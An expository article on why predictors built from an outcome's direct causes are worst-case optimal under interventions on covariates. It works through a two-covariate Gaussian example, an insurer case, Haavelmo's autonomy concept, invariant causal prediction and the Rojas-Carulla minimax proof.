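# When predicting from an outcome's direct causes is worst-case optimal: the minimax theorem for arbitrary interventions on covariates

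## The prediction problem and its terms

In statistics and machine learning, distribution generalization is the problem of predicting a quantity under conditions that differ from those behind the training data. A new population, a new experimental setting or a deliberate action can change how variables are associated, and associations that gave accurate predictions in training may then become unstable (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026, *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*). The outcome Y is the quantity to be predicted. The covariates X are the measured variables available for predicting it, and a predictor is any rule f that turns values of X into a guess at Y.

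If interventions can set every covariate to any value but leave the mechanism that produces the outcome unchanged, and if no unmeasured variable affects both the outcome and a covariate, then no predictor has a smaller worst-case error than the best predictor built from the outcome's direct causes alone. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, proved a theorem that covers this case, and Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, called the result well known. It can seem slightly odd at first, because the direct causes alone are often not the best basis for prediction on the training data.

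*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that predicts the probability that a driver will submit a claim from the car's color and number of safety features. Both correlate with claims, but only the safety features are a cause. Drivers can get quotes on the insurer's website and then change either one. Installing safety features changes both the predicted probability and the true one. Drivers who choose a different color may get a cheaper policy while their chance of a claim stays the same, and the insurer's predictions become inaccurate once enough of them do this.

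### Structural equations and interventions

The proof defines "cause" using a structural causal model, which is a set of equations, one per variable. Each equation gives its variable as a function of that variable's direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything else. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues require the noise terms to be jointly independent and the arrows from causes to effects to form no loops. The outcome's direct causes, called its parents, are the other variables in its equation.

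A model with two covariates is enough to show the whole problem. It is a version of the first example in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues:

X1 ~ N(0, 1)

Y = X1 + e

X2 = Y + u

Here N(0, 1) is the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1, and e and u are standard normal noise terms, independent of each other and of X1. Each equation assigns the value on its right side to the variable on its left, as in a computer program. Rearranging the last equation as Y = X2 − u is valid algebra but false as a causal statement, because changing Y changes X2, while forcing X2 to a new value does not change Y. So X1 is the only parent of Y, and X2 is an effect of Y.

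An intervention replaces the equation of one or more variables and leaves all other equations unchanged. A hard intervention replaces the equation with a constant, such as X2 = 10. A randomized intervention draws the variable from some distribution, independently of everything else in the model. A shift intervention keeps the old equation and adds an amount to it, as in X2 = Y + u + 4.

Papers use these labels differently. *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019) calls an intervention hard if it cuts a variable off from its old causes, whether it forces a single value or a whole distribution on the variable. *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (2022) calls the second, randomized kind "soft". *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) gives biological examples, listing a perfect gene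 knockout as a hard intervention and gene silencing, which reduces a gene's activity, as a soft one. The classification hardly matters for the minimax theorem, because the theorem allows every kind of intervention on the covariates.

The test family is the set of distributions that may occur when the predictor is in use. In the basic setting, it contains every distribution that some intervention on the covariates can produce, but none in which the outcome's equation has changed. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, splits this restriction into two informal conditions: a change of environment does not act directly on the outcome, and it does not alter the mechanism between the covariates and the outcome.

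The remaining condition rules out hidden confounders, which are unmeasured variables that affect both the outcome and a covariate. For the insurer, a driver's caution could be one. If cautious drivers buy more safety features and would have fewer accidents even without them, the insurer's data would overstate how much the features reduce accidents.

### Two predictors under one intervention

A loss function measures the error of a prediction f(X) of the outcome Y from the covariates X. Squared-error loss is (Y − f(X))², and the risk of f is its expected loss under a given distribution. The predictor with the smallest risk under squared error is the conditional mean, which is the average of Y among cases with the same covariate values.

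In the example, the conditional mean of Y given both covariates in the training data is (x1 + x2)/2. To check this, substitute the equations into its error:

Y − (X1 + X2)/2 = (e − u)/2

X1 cancels, leaving an error of (e − u)/2, with mean square (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. This error is uncorrelated with X1 and X2. Because all the variables are jointly normal, it is also independent of them, so no other function of the covariates could predict Y better. The parent predictor is the conditional mean of Y given only its parents, which is x1 because e has mean zero. Its error is e, with mean square 1, so ignoring X2 doubles the mean squared error on training data.

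Now suppose that an intervention sets X2 to a constant c. The equation for Y is what it was, so the parent predictor still misses by e and its expected loss is still 1. For the other predictor,

Y − (X1 + c)/2 = X1/2 + e − c/2

with mean square 1/4 + 1 + c²/4, or 1.25 + c²/4. Even the most favorable constant, c = 0, leaves it with a larger error than the parent predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues use c = 1,000,000 as their illustration, which here gives an expected loss of about 250 billion. Other interventions on X2 are milder:

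| Equation for X2 at test time | Error of (x1 + x2)/2 | Error of x1 |
|---|---|---|
| Y + u (as in training) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Y + u + 1 (small shift) | 0.75 | 1 |
| Y + u + 4 (large shift) | 4.5 | 1 |
| 0 (hard) | 1.25 | 1 |
| 10 (hard) | 26.25 | 1 |
| independent draw from N(0, 3) (randomized) | 2 | 1 |

In the randomized case, X2 is an independent draw from N(0, 3), the same distribution it had in training, so each covariate's individual distribution is unchanged. But the error of the predictor that uses both covariates quadruples, because X2 no longer carries any information about Y. Under the small shift, this predictor keeps its advantage, which suggests that the strength of the permitted interventions will matter.

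Interventions on X1 alone harm neither predictor. Y shifts with X1 and X2 shifts with Y, so the two errors remain (e − u)/2 and e. The harm comes entirely from X2, the covariate that is an effect of the outcome, and least squares can weight such a covariate heavily. In the original version of the example, X1 and the outcome's noise each have variance 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, so the regression weights on X2 are 10/11 and 20/21.

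Given X1 = x1, Y is normal with mean x1 and variance 1, before and after every intervention in the table. Given both covariates, Y has mean (x1 + x2)/2 and variance 1/2 in training, but mean x1 and variance 1 once X2 is a constant. A set of covariates S is an invariant set if the conditional distribution of the outcome given S is the same throughout the test family. So X1 alone is an invariant set, but X1 and X2 together are not. The invariant predictor f_S is the best predictor given S, and it is called the parent predictor when S is the set of parents. The parents always form an invariant set under the conditions above, because no intervention changes the outcome's equation, which determines how Y depends on them.

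The parent predictor's error can vary across interventions even when the conditional distribution is invariant. Kühne and colleagues show that if the noise enters the outcome's equation additively and is independent of the parents, the predictor's expected squared error equals the noise variance under every allowed intervention. The example has this form, which explains the column of ones. Without additive noise, an intervention can change the error by shifting the parents toward values at which the outcome is harder to predict.

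### Worst case and average case

The worst-case risk of a predictor is the supremum of its expected loss over the test family: the largest value, or, where there is no largest value, the smallest number that the losses never exceed (infinity, if they grow without limit). A minimax predictor is one with the smallest worst-case risk. In symbols, with 𝒫 for the test family, it solves

min over f of sup over P in 𝒫 of E_P[(Y − f(X))²]

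where E_P is the average under the distribution P. Christiansen and colleagues caution that such a problem need not have a solution, and that a solution need not be unique.

In the example, the predictor (x1 + x2)/2 has infinite worst-case risk, since 1.25 + c²/4 grows without bound in c. The same is true of any rule a·x1 + b·x2 in which b is not zero. The parent predictor, x1, has a worst-case risk of 1. No predictor can do better, even one that uses X2 nonlinearly, because the test family includes the intervention that makes X2 a constant. Under that intervention X2 is useless for prediction, and the lowest error achievable from X1 is the variance of e, which is 1. The parent predictor's error on the training data is 0.5 higher than that of (x1 + x2)/2, but its error never exceeds 1 anywhere in the family. Low error on the training distribution does not reduce a predictor's worst-case risk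 if its error is higher elsewhere in the family.

The minimax-optimal predictor depends on which distributions the family contains. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, note that if the family contains only the training distribution, the minimax problem reduces to ordinary least squares, which in the example would give (x1 + x2)/2. A common alternative is to include all distributions within some distance of the training one. Yang and colleagues object that a distance large enough to cover the relevant shifts may also include changes that the data-generating mechanism could never produce, while a smaller one may leave out shifts that matter. A causal model instead defines the family by specifying which equations may change. The resulting family can include distributions very far from the training data, such as one with X2 = 1,000,000,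 and still exclude a small change in how Y responds to X1. Some restriction is unavoidable, since no predictor can generalize to arbitrary test distributions.

The main alternative to the worst-case criterion is average performance. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) compare the two in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*. The average-case problem puts a probability distribution on the environments and minimizes the mean risk, while the worst-case problem needs no such distribution. Suppose that X2 is stuck at 10 in a fraction p of test environments and behaves as in training in the rest. The average error of (x1 + x2)/2 is then 0.5 + 25.75p, which is below 1, the error from using x1 alone, when p is under about 1.9 percent. Someone who cared about the average and trusted that p was 1 percent should use both covariates and accept an error of 26.25 in the environments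 where X2 is stuck. The worst-case ranking of the two predictors is the same for every p above zero.

The criteria sometimes agree. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues studied average error when the outcome's effect on the last covariate varies from task to task, so that X2 = γY + u with a random coefficient γ. They proved that when γ has mean zero, least squares on the pooled training data has an average test error at least as large as that of the invariant predictor. In the running example, where training had γ = 1, the average error of (x1 + x2)/2 is then 1.5 plus half the variance of γ, compared with 1 for the parent predictor. If γ instead varies around its training value of 1, the average error of (x1 + x2)/2 is 0.5 plus half the variance, so the parent predictor does better only when the variance exceeds 1. This fits the second half of their result, which requires the tasks to be diverse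 enough when the mean is not zero.

Eastwood and colleagues object that the best predictors on average can do badly on large parts of the family, and that worst-case predictors tend to be too conservative because they guard against environments that hardly ever occur. They propose minimizing a quantile of the risk instead, so that the predictor does well with a chosen probability α. Setting α = 1 gives the worst-case criterion. With p at 1 percent and α at 0.95, the quantile criterion would also favor using both covariates.

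The charge of conservatism is fair when the environments are drawn from a roughly stable distribution. It has less force for the insurer, because customers choose their interventions after seeing the predictor, which leaves no fixed p to estimate beforehand. Kühne and colleagues point out that the worst-case risk is an upper bound on the insurer's loss whatever the customers are trying to achieve. They also simulated such a game in a linear model with normal noise, using a neural network trained to choose the interventions. The predictor that used every covariate did well when interventions were weak, but its error rose sharply as the permitted strength grew, while the parent predictor's error stayed constant.

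## Why direct causes keep predicting under intervention: ideas from 1944 to 2016

In the running example, the parent predictor's error stays at 1 because no intervention on the covariates changes the distribution of Y given X1. Economists had the idea behind this by the 1940s, long before anyone used it to prove a theorem about worst-case error. They wanted to know which of their equations would still hold after a change of policy.

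### Autonomous and confluent relations

Trygve Haavelmo (1944), in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, asked why a simple relation that fits one set of economic data often fails to fit the next. He compared it to the relation between the position of a car's gas pedal and the car's top speed. Speed tests on a flat, dry road might establish that relation very accurately, but it could fail as soon as any working part of the car changed. Haavelmo said that such a relation has very little autonomy, while the laws of friction and thermodynamics have a great deal, because they describe how some parts of the car work regardless of what happens in the others.

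His definition starts from a class of structures, which are the systems of equations that might come to describe the economy. A relation is autonomous with respect to the structures in which it still holds, and the more of them there are, the more autonomy it has. A relation derived by combining two or more others is "confluent". It never has more autonomy than the relations it came from and usually has less, since a change in any of them can make it fail.

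The predictor (x1 + x2)/2 comes from a confluent relation in exactly this sense. Averaging Y = X1 + e and Y = X2 − u gives

Y = (X1 + X2)/2 + (e − u)/2

which is the regression of Y on both covariates. It holds only as long as the equations for Y and X2 both do.

One of Haavelmo's examples concerns interest rates. In his model, prices rise when banks lend more than savers deposit, and fall when the bank rate is above a "normal" rate at which lending equals saving. Suppose that for some years the banks raise their rate whenever lending exceeds saving, and lower it whenever saving exceeds lending. Combining the equations then gives a relation where prices and the interest rate move in the same direction. Anyone who used this relation to choose a policy would expect higher rates to push prices up. The rate resembles X2 because, during those years, it responds to the credit expansion that also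 moves prices. The relation no longer holds once the banks set the rate in some other way.

In the formal version of the argument, Haavelmo replaced one equation of a system and kept all the others, which is how an intervention works in a structural causal model. *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (Pearl, 2014) traces the modern framework back to this work. Haavelmo also insisted that an equation's form doesn't show whether it is autonomous. Equations in two models can have the same form even though only one would still hold after a change of policy. Finding autonomous equations takes factual knowledge and realistic assumptions, and he called it an art.

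Haavelmo took the term "autonomy" from a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch. In a 1989 history of the idea, quoted in Juselius's *Haavelmo's Probability Approach and the Cointegrated VAR* (2012), John Aldrich placed autonomy at the center of Frisch's concepts, described how they reached econometrics through Haavelmo, and noted that economists had come to prefer the name "structural invariance". A discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* distinguishes two senses of the word. Frisch meant that a feature such as a parameter stays the same when other things change. Tjalling Koopmans used it for a relation that can be moved from one model to another. The parent predictor relies on both senses, since it applies a relation learned in the training model to an altered one. Christiansen and colleagues treat invariance, autonomy and modularity as names for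 the same principle.

### The derivation

In *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015; journal version 2016), Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proved that the outcome's parents form an invariant set in linear models, but the argument does not need linearity. Let g be any function and e the outcome's noise term.

1. Write the outcome's equation as Y = g(parents, e). If the model has no cycles, each parent is a function of its own noise term and those of its ancestors, and neither Y nor e enters the calculation. If e is independent of those noise terms, it is also independent of the parents.

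2. Condition on the parents having the values x. Then Y = g(x, e), and because e is independent of the parents, learning their values does not change its distribution. So P(Y ≤ y | parents = x) = P(g(x, e) ≤ y). The right side depends only on g and the distribution of e.

3. Replace the equations of any covariates. If nobody intervenes on Y, and if replacing some equations leaves the others alone, then g and the distribution of e are what they were.

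4. Check that e is still independent of the parents. The new equations may contain new noise, provided that it too is independent of e. They may also use different covariates, provided that they create no cycle through Y. Step 1 then applies to the altered model, and step 2 gives the same conditional distribution as before.

An intervention violates step 3 if it changes the outcome's equation, say to Y = 2·X1 + e, whether directly or as a side effect. For example, if a regulator subsidized safety features and, in the same reform, changed what counts as an insurance claim, the insurer's old estimate of claims given safety features would no longer apply.

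A hidden confounder of Y and one of its parents breaks step 1, because e is then related to that parent. Christiansen and colleagues point out that the distribution of Y given both the covariates and the hidden variable would still be invariant, but a predictor cannot use an unmeasured variable. The derivation still holds with some other hidden variables, because Peters and colleagues require only that e be independent of the noise terms of Y's ancestors. For example, an unmeasured variable that affected Y and X2, but not X1, would not break the invariance given X1.

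Cycles cause a similar problem. Suppose an intervention replaces the equation for X1 with X1 = Y/2 + v, where v is new standard normal noise, so that X1 and Y now affect each other. Solving this together with Y = X1 + e gives X1 = 2v + e. Because X1 now depends on e, the mean of Y given X1 = x is 1.2x instead of x. Peters and colleagues allow some feedback among the covariates, but none that passes through the outcome.

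The causes also have to be direct. If X1 had a cause of its own, X0, with X1 = X0 + v, the mean of Y given X0 = x0 would be x0 in training. After an intervention that set X1 to zero, that mean would be zero for every x0. Leaving out one of several direct causes can also break invariance, because an intervention may change the one left out.

None of this shows that the parent predictor has the smallest worst-case risk, which takes a separate proof.

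### Covariate shift

Many methods for changing environments rest on another assumption, covariate shift, under which the distribution of the covariates may change but the distribution of Y given all of them stays the same. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues treat this as the special case in which the invariant set contains every covariate, so assuming only that some subset is invariant is weaker.

In the running example, covariate shift fails when someone intervenes on X2. Suppose X1 = 1 and X2 = 3. In training, X2 − X1 = e + u, so e + u = 2. The two noise terms have the same variance, so e accounts for half of this sum on average, and the mean of Y is 1 + 1 = 2. If someone has instead set X2 to 3, the covariates give no information about e, which has mean 0, so the mean of Y is 1. Under the shift X2 = Y + u + 4, the same values imply that e + u = −2, so the mean of Y is 0. The same covariate values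 therefore require a prediction of 2, 1 or 0, depending on how X2 was generated. Step 2 of the derivation fails for this pair of covariates because X2 contains e.

Interventions on X1 alone do not have this effect, because X2 − X1 is still e + u. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) gives the corresponding condition for covariates that include both causes and effects of the outcome: covariate shift holds only if the change of environment does not act on the effects. People who assume covariate shift are therefore making a causal assumption, even if they don't draw a causal diagram.

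In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues had already asked when covariate shift is plausible. They distinguished causal prediction, which predicts an effect from its cause, from anticausal prediction, which predicts a cause from its effect. Recognizing handwritten digits is anticausal because the writer's intention to write a 7, for example, causes the image. In *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), Schölkopf recalls noticing that machine-learning classifiers more often seemed to solve anticausal problems.

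The main assumption in "On Causal and Anticausal Learning" (2012) is that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect contains no information about the distribution of the cause. If so, when Y is predicted from its cause X, a change in the distribution of X gives no reason to expect a change in the distribution of Y given X. The paper's example is predicting how cells splice genetic sequences, which differ between species even though the basic splicing mechanism may be stable. The paper also warns that a rule fitted to limited data may still need adapting, because it may fit well only where the training inputs were common.

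Anticausal prediction, such as predicting Y from X2 alone, is not stable in this way. In training, Y has variance 2 and X2 has variance 3, so the best prediction is 2/3 of x2. If an intervention raises the variance of X1 from 1 to 4, the variance of Y rises to 5 and that of X2 to 6. The best prediction then becomes 5/6 of x2, even though the equation X2 = Y + u has not changed.

Researchers can test the assumption about mechanisms with semi-supervised learning, which adds inputs with unknown outcomes to the training data. If the distribution of the inputs contains no information about the mechanism, these extra inputs should be useless for causal prediction, but they may help in the anticausal case. Schölkopf and colleagues did not prove this, but they found support for it in the results of three earlier studies, and *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) mentions similar results for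 natural language processing. This evidence concerns a stronger claim than the derivation needs, because an equation can still hold under interventions on its inputs even if its form happens to be related to the distribution those inputs had in training.

### Using invariance to find causes

Peters and colleagues reversed the argument. If the parents always form an invariant set, a set of covariates that is not invariant cannot be the set of parents. Their method, invariant causal prediction, needs data from several environments, but the analyst need not know which interventions produced them. For every subset of the covariates, the analyst tests whether Y depends on that subset in the same way in all the environments. In the linear version, this means testing whether the regression coefficients and the residual variance are the same. The estimated parents are the covariates that belong to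 every subset that passes.

If each test wrongly rejects an invariant set with probability at most α, the set of true parents passes with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it passes, the estimate contains only parents, because the estimate is the intersection of all the subsets that pass. The estimate may still miss some parents or be empty.

The running example has four subsets to test. The table gives the mean and variance of Y given each of them, in training and in two other environments.

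| Given | Training | X1 has variance 4 | X2 shifted by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0; 2 | 0; 5 | 0; 2 |
| X1 | x1; 1 | x1; 1 | x1; 1 |
| X2 | 2·x2/3; 2/3 | 5·x2/6; 5/6 | 2·(x2 − 4)/3; 2/3 |
| X1 and X2 | (x1 + x2)/2; 1/2 | (x1 + x2)/2; 1/2 | (x1 + x2 − 4)/2; 1/2 |

With unlimited data from training and the environment that changes X1, the subsets that pass are X1 alone and X1 with X2. The method returns their intersection, X1, which is the parent. With data from training and the environment that shifts X2, the empty set and X1 alone pass, so the intersection is empty and the method returns no causes. Interventions on an effect of the outcome can only rule that effect out as a parent. With all three environments, X1 is the only subset that passes. With training data alone, every subset passes and the output is again empty.

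More generally, Peters and colleagues showed that in linear models with normal noise, separate interventions on each covariate are enough to identify all the parents, if each intervention sets its covariate to a value other than the training mean. They also looked for invariance in data from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, clearly varied more in the knockout data than in the observational data, although none of the knockouts targeted it. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, they found no significant difference between the two datasets. This is compatible with at least approximate invariance, but the test may have missed a real difference.

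### Training environments and test environments

A set that passes such tests is, at best, invariant across the environments that supplied the data. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues therefore assume separately that the set is invariant across the training environments and that this invariance extends to the test environment. The first assumption can be tested, but testing the second requires outcomes from the test environment.

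The first two columns of the table show how the two can differ. In those columns, X1 alone and X1 with X2 both pass. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues are more interested in prediction than in causes, so their method selects the passing subset with the smallest validation error. Here it would select both covariates, which give an error of 0.5, compared with 1 for X1 alone. A later intervention on X2 could then make that error arbitrarily large. They acknowledge that if several sets are invariant in training and only some remain so at test time, one cannot tell from the training data which ones will.

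Keeping only the covariates common to all passing subsets does not always solve the problem. If the training environments differ only in a shift of X2, no covariates remain, and the best prediction is the mean of Y, which is zero. The error is then 2 in training and 1 + c² once someone sets X1 to c, while the parent predictor's error would still be 1. The method offers a guarantee against naming false causes, but it can miss true ones, and an incomplete set of parents need not be invariant.

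Haavelmo made much the same distinction in 1944 between a relation's persistence, which depends on the changes that actually occur, and its autonomy, which depends on a class of hypothetical changes, most of which never appear in the data. Knowledge of where interventions may act can support the assumption about the test environment. Peters and colleagues think that in many applications one can often verify that nobody intervenes on the outcome itself. The insurer, for instance, may know that its customers can repaint their cars and install safety features, and can ask whether anything else about how claims arise is likely to change.

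## The theorem of 2015 to 2018 and its proof

Invariance alone does not make the parent predictor minimax. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues supplied the missing proof in a paper that first circulated in 2015 and appeared in a journal in 2018. Theorem 1 is the linear version of the result, and Theorem 4, in an appendix, is more general. Both start from a set S that is invariant for whatever reason, without mentioning causes, and compare f_S with predictors that may also use the remaining covariates, N.

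### What the theorem states

The test family 𝒫 contains every joint distribution of X and Y that meets two conditions:

- Y has the same conditional distribution given the covariates in S as it had in training.
- X and Y have a joint density with respect to a product measure μ, which is the same for the whole family.

The density condition is technical. For continuous variables, μ can be ordinary volume, and the condition then excludes fixing a variable at a single value, such as X2 = 10, but allows X2 to be normal with mean 10 and a tiny variance. Subject to this condition, the covariates in S may follow a new distribution, and those in N may depend on S and Y in any way.

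According to Theorem 4, if S is invariant across the training tasks, then

f_S ∈ argmin over continuous f of sup over P in 𝒫 of E_P[(Y − f(X))²]

In words, no continuous predictor has a smaller worst-case risk than f_S, though others may tie with it.

Theorem 1 also assumes that Y = α·X_S + ε in every training task, where α is a vector of weights and ε is noise independent of X_S with the same distribution in each task. The invariant predictor is then linear, with zero weight on every covariate in N, and no linear predictor has a smaller worst-case risk.

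If S is X1 alone in the running example, the family contains every joint density in which Y, given X1 = x1, is normal with mean x1 and variance 1. X2 might be a noisy copy of Y, a noisy copy of −Y, or pure noise. The predictor x1 is minimax over this family.

### The three steps

Let f be any predictor other than f_S. The idea is to find, for each distribution Q in the family, another distribution P in the family on which f does at least as badly as f_S does on Q.

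1. **The decoupled distribution is in the family.** Let Q be any distribution in 𝒫, with density q(x_S, x_N, y). Define P as the distribution with density

 p(x_S, x_N, y) = q(x_S, y) · q(x_N)

Under P, the covariates in N are independent of S and Y, while S and Y have the same joint distribution as under Q. So Y has the same conditional distribution given S under both, and P belongs to 𝒫.

2. **Under the decoupled distribution, no predictor beats f_S.** Hold the covariates in N at any values x_N. What remains of f is a function of x_S alone, and because N is independent of S and Y, fixing x_N does not change how S and Y are distributed. Among functions of x_S, the conditional mean f_S has the smallest expected squared error. This is true for every x_N, so it is also true on average:

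 E_P[(Y − f(X))²] ≥ E_P[(Y − f_S(X))²]

3. **f_S has the same risk under both distributions.** Its loss depends only on S and Y, and their joint distribution is the same under P and Q:

 E_P[(Y − f_S(X))²] = E_Q[(Y − f_S(X))²]

Steps 2 and 3 together show that the risk of f under P is at least the risk of f_S under Q. The worst-case risk of f is therefore at least the risk of f_S under Q. Since Q could be any distribution in the family, the worst-case risk of f is at least the worst-case risk of f_S, which completes the proof.

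Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call this setting adversarial, but an opponent choosing the test distribution would not need to see the predictor first. P depends on Q and not on f, so the same decoupled distribution works against every rival. The inequality does not require linearity or continuity, which matter only for whether f_S belongs to the class of predictors being compared. The proof uses squared error only in step 2, so it extends to other losses that the conditional mean minimizes.

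### The decoupled distribution in numbers

In the running example, decoupling the training distribution gives the randomized intervention from the first section, where X2 is drawn independently from N(0, 3). The predictor a·x1 + b·x2 then has an expected squared error of 1 + (1 − a)² + 3b². This is smallest when a = 1 and b = 0, so x1 is the best linear predictor, with an error of 1, compared with 2 for (x1 + x2)/2.

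The proof applies the same operation to every distribution in the family. The table shows five of these distributions, and the error of x1 is 1 in each, before and after decoupling.

| Starting distribution | Error of (x1 + x2)/2 before decoupling | After decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| training | 0.5 | 2 |
| X1 has variance 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| X2 = Y + u + 4 | 4.5 | 6 |
| X2 = −Y + u | 3.5 | 2 |
| X2 is an independent draw from N(10, 1) | 26.5 | 26.5 |

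The row with X2 = −Y + u shows that decoupling can reduce a rival predictor's error. A predictor that relies on X2 rising with Y does worse when X2 falls with Y than when X2 is noise. The decoupled distribution therefore need not be the worst one for the rival, but the proof requires only that the rival do no better than f_S under that distribution.

Much smaller families can give the same answer if one considers only linear predictors. Yang and colleagues work through a model in which the outcome has one parent and one effect, and only the mechanism of the effect varies, across three distributions. In one of these the effect's noise is three times its usual size, and in another the effect responds to the outcome with the opposite sign. If β1 is the weight on the parent and β2 the weight on the effect, the average risk over these two is

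4.01 + (β1 − 2)² + 19.31·β2²

where 4.01 is the variance of the outcome's noise and 2 is the parent's true coefficient. The larger of two risks is never below their average, so no linear predictor has a worst-case risk under 4.01. The parent predictor achieves 4.01 in all three distributions, and it is the only linear predictor that does so. It is still not the best predictor for any one of the three taken separately.

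The running example needs only two distributions, X2 = Y + u and X2 = −Y + u. In an equal mixture of the two, X2 is uncorrelated with X1 and Y, and a linear predictor can use only correlations. So the error of a·x1 + b·x2, averaged over both distributions, is 1 + (1 − a)² + 3b², the same as under the decoupled distribution.

But being uncorrelated is weaker than being independent, and a nonlinear predictor can exploit the difference. When x1 is far from zero, the sign of x1·x2 usually reveals which of the two equations is in force. The best predictor for the mixture is

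(x1 + x2·tanh(x1·x2/2))/2

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Its expected error is below 1 under both equations, so x1 is not minimax among all predictors over these two distributions. Step 1 rules this out by including a distribution in which X2 carries no information of any kind about Y.

### From the statistical family to interventions

Suppose a structural causal model generates the data and S is the set of Y's parents. Every intervention on the covariates then preserves the distribution of Y given S. The three steps also work for the family of intervention distributions, as long as it contains the decoupled distribution for each member.

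It does if one can intervene on all the covariates jointly. The intervention draws the parents from their joint distribution under Q and, independently, the covariates in N from theirs. The outcome's equation still produces Y from the parents as before, so S and Y have the same joint distribution as under Q, and N is independent of both. In the running example, randomizing X2 is enough, because nothing else depends on it.

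Randomizing only the covariates in N does not always make them independent of the parents. Suppose, as before, that X0 causes X1, with X1 = X0 + v. If X0 is drawn at random, X1 still depends on it. To make the two independent, the intervention must also replace the equation for X1 and draw X1 independently from its old distribution. The argument therefore relies on being able to intervene on the parents as well as the other covariates, and step 1 can fail when some covariates cannot be intervened on.

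When the new equations may use any inputs that create no cycle, the match between interventions and the theorem's family is nearly exact. One can write any density in the family as

q(x_S) · q(y | x_S) · q(x_N | x_S, y)

An intervention can produce it by drawing the parents from q(x_S), letting the outcome's own equation generate Y, and then drawing the covariates in N from their distribution given the parents and Y. The last step may require a covariate to respond to variables that did not affect it in training. Arjovsky's doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2019), gives the example of rerouting the flow of a fluid from one city to another, which makes one variable a copy of another. If such interventions are allowed and S is the set of parents, 𝒫 is the set of all intervention distributions that have densities. For other invariant sets, the two families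 generally differ.

Christiansen and colleagues start directly from interventions. They assume that Y = f(X) + ξ, where f is the causal function, which depends only on the parents, and ξ is noise with mean zero. For any rival g, the risk under an intervention on the covariates is

E[(f(X) − g(X))²] + E[ξ²] + 2·E[ξ·(f(X) − g(X))]

The noise variance E[ξ²] is the same under every intervention. Another predictor can do better than f only if the last term is negative, which requires the covariates to carry information about the noise.

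In the running example, ξ is e, and X2 contains e in training. For the predictor (x1 + x2)/2, the three terms in training are 0.5, 1 and −1, which sum to 0.5. Under the decoupled distribution they are 1, 1 and 0, which sum to 2. The predictor loses its advantage because X2 no longer carries any information about e, and its departure from the causal function also adds more error.

Christiansen and colleagues write the noise as a function of a variable H, which may be hidden, and call an intervention "confounding-removing" if it makes the covariates independent of H. Their framework can represent an effect such as X2 by treating the outcome's own noise as H. They proved that the causal function is minimax if the family contains at least one confounding-removing intervention. Under that intervention, the causal function has risk E[ξ²], and every other function has at least that risk. The version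 with additive noise independent of the parents is especially simple, because the causal function's risk is then E[ξ²] under every intervention. Without such noise, the risk of f_S can vary between distributions, so the proof of Theorem 4 decouples each Q separately.

They also proved a result for linear models that requires no decoupling. Consider the weighted sums of the covariates whose squared weights sum to 1, and suppose that for any bound, some intervention raises the mean square of every such sum above it. Shifts of arbitrary size satisfy this condition, even though a shifted X2 still depends on Y. Any other linear predictor differs from the causal function by a weighted sum of the covariates, so the first term of its risk grows without limit. The last term can offset only part of this growth, because it increases in proportion to the square root of the first. The causal function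 is therefore the only minimax predictor among linear ones.

### A shorter proof for hard interventions

If 𝒫 uses ordinary volume as its measure, it leaves out the simplest interventions, which set covariates to constants. These have a proof of their own. Write do(x) for the intervention that sets all the covariates at once to the values in x, and let S be the set of parents. Under do(x), Y has the distribution that it has given X_S = x_S, with mean f_S(x_S) and variance Var(Y | x_S). The prediction is a single number, f(x). The expected squared distance between a random quantity and a fixed number is the variance of the quantity plus the squared distance from its mean, so the risk of f under do(x) is

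Var(Y | x_S) + (f(x) − f_S(x_S))²

The choice of predictor does not affect the variance. The squared term is zero for f_S and nonnegative for every other predictor, so f_S has the smallest risk at each x and therefore the smallest supremum over all x.

Allowing other interventions does not change this conclusion. Under any of them, the risk of f_S is an average of Var(Y | X_S) over the new distribution of the parents, so it cannot exceed the supremum of that variance. Adding these interventions to the family therefore leaves the worst-case risk of f_S unchanged and cannot lower that of any other predictor.

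In the running example, the risk of (x1 + x2)/2 under do(x) is 1 + (x2 − x1)²/4. With x1 = 0 and x2 = 10, the risk is 26. If X1 keeps its training distribution and only X2 is set to 10, averaging the formula over X1 gives 26.25, the error found for that hard intervention in the first section.

In the insurer's problem, the variance depends on the parents. Suppose a claim is coded as 1 and no claim as 0, and the chance of a claim is 0.3 for cars without extra safety features and 0.1 for cars with them. The variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 without the features and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 with them. The parent predictor's worst-case risk is 0.21, whatever colors the drivers choose. If the insurer instead predicts 0.2 for gray cars without the features, the risk for those cars is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22, which is already higher than 0.21.

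An intervention that depends on other variables can do more damage to a given rival than any constant. Suppose that X2 must stay between −3 and 3. Holding it at 3 gives (x1 + x2)/2 an error of 3.5, but setting it to −3 when Y is positive and to 3 when Y is negative gives an error of about 6.04. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) proves that, for a predictor based on a given subset of covariates, the worst case occurs when each intervened variable is a deterministic function of its own causes. The risk under a random mechanism is an average over the values it might produce, so some deterministic rule does at least as much damage. Constants are still enough to prove that the parent predictor is minimax, because the harsher rules do not raise its worst-case risk.

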